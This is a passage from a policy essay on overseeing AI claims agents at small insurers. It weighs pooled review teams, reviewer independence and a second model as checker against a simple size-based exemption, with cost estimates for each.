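Small insurers could also pool the work that belongs to deployers, for example through a trade association that employs reviewers. Insurers told EIOPA that a shortage of skilled staff was one of the main obstacles to using AI, so pooling may be the only way some of them can get competent reviewers. If 50 insurers each paid EUR 10,000 a year, they could probably afford a team of about five.

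The team would also see faults that no single insurer could. In a normal month A's agent wrongly refuses about seven claims. If an update roughly doubled that to 13, A might put it down to bad luck. Across 50 insurers, the monthly total would rise from about 330 to 670, an increase too large to mistake for chance.

When insurers outsource oversight, EIOPA expects the companies involved to be independent of each other, so the vendor shouldn't check its own agent. If the reviewers use AI, they would do well to choose a different model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research which found that equally accurate models often disagree about particular people, so a second model may flag a refusal that the first would repeat.

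Pooling also has drawbacks. The insurers would have to share customers' personal data with the reviewers, and competition authorities might object if rivals used the arrangement to coordinate how much they pay. Some insurers might also become less careful because they assume someone else is checking.

### The best case for a simple size exemption

A size exemption is easier to apply than a scale based on authority. A's managers can tell from last year's accounts which rules apply, whereas with the scale they may need a lawyer. Supervisors can also check the answer without understanding the software.

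The sums at stake are also small. On the figures above, A's agent costs customers EUR 224,000 a year, so a duty costing A EUR 250,000 would do more harm than good even if it prevented every wrongful refusal. Without such a duty, general insurance law would still apply, and customers could still complain and sue. There is no good evidence that small deployers are more dangerous per customer than large ones.

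Complicated rules might even keep small insurers from using good agents. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than A's staff, and someone checks its refusals, customers are worse off when compliance costs deter A from using it.

These are strong reasons to exempt A from an expensive audit, but not from a payment cap or the EUR 10,000 review of refusals that would save its customers EUR 112,000. They also depend on small insurers' mistakes staying small, which is much less certain when 100 insurers rent the same agent.
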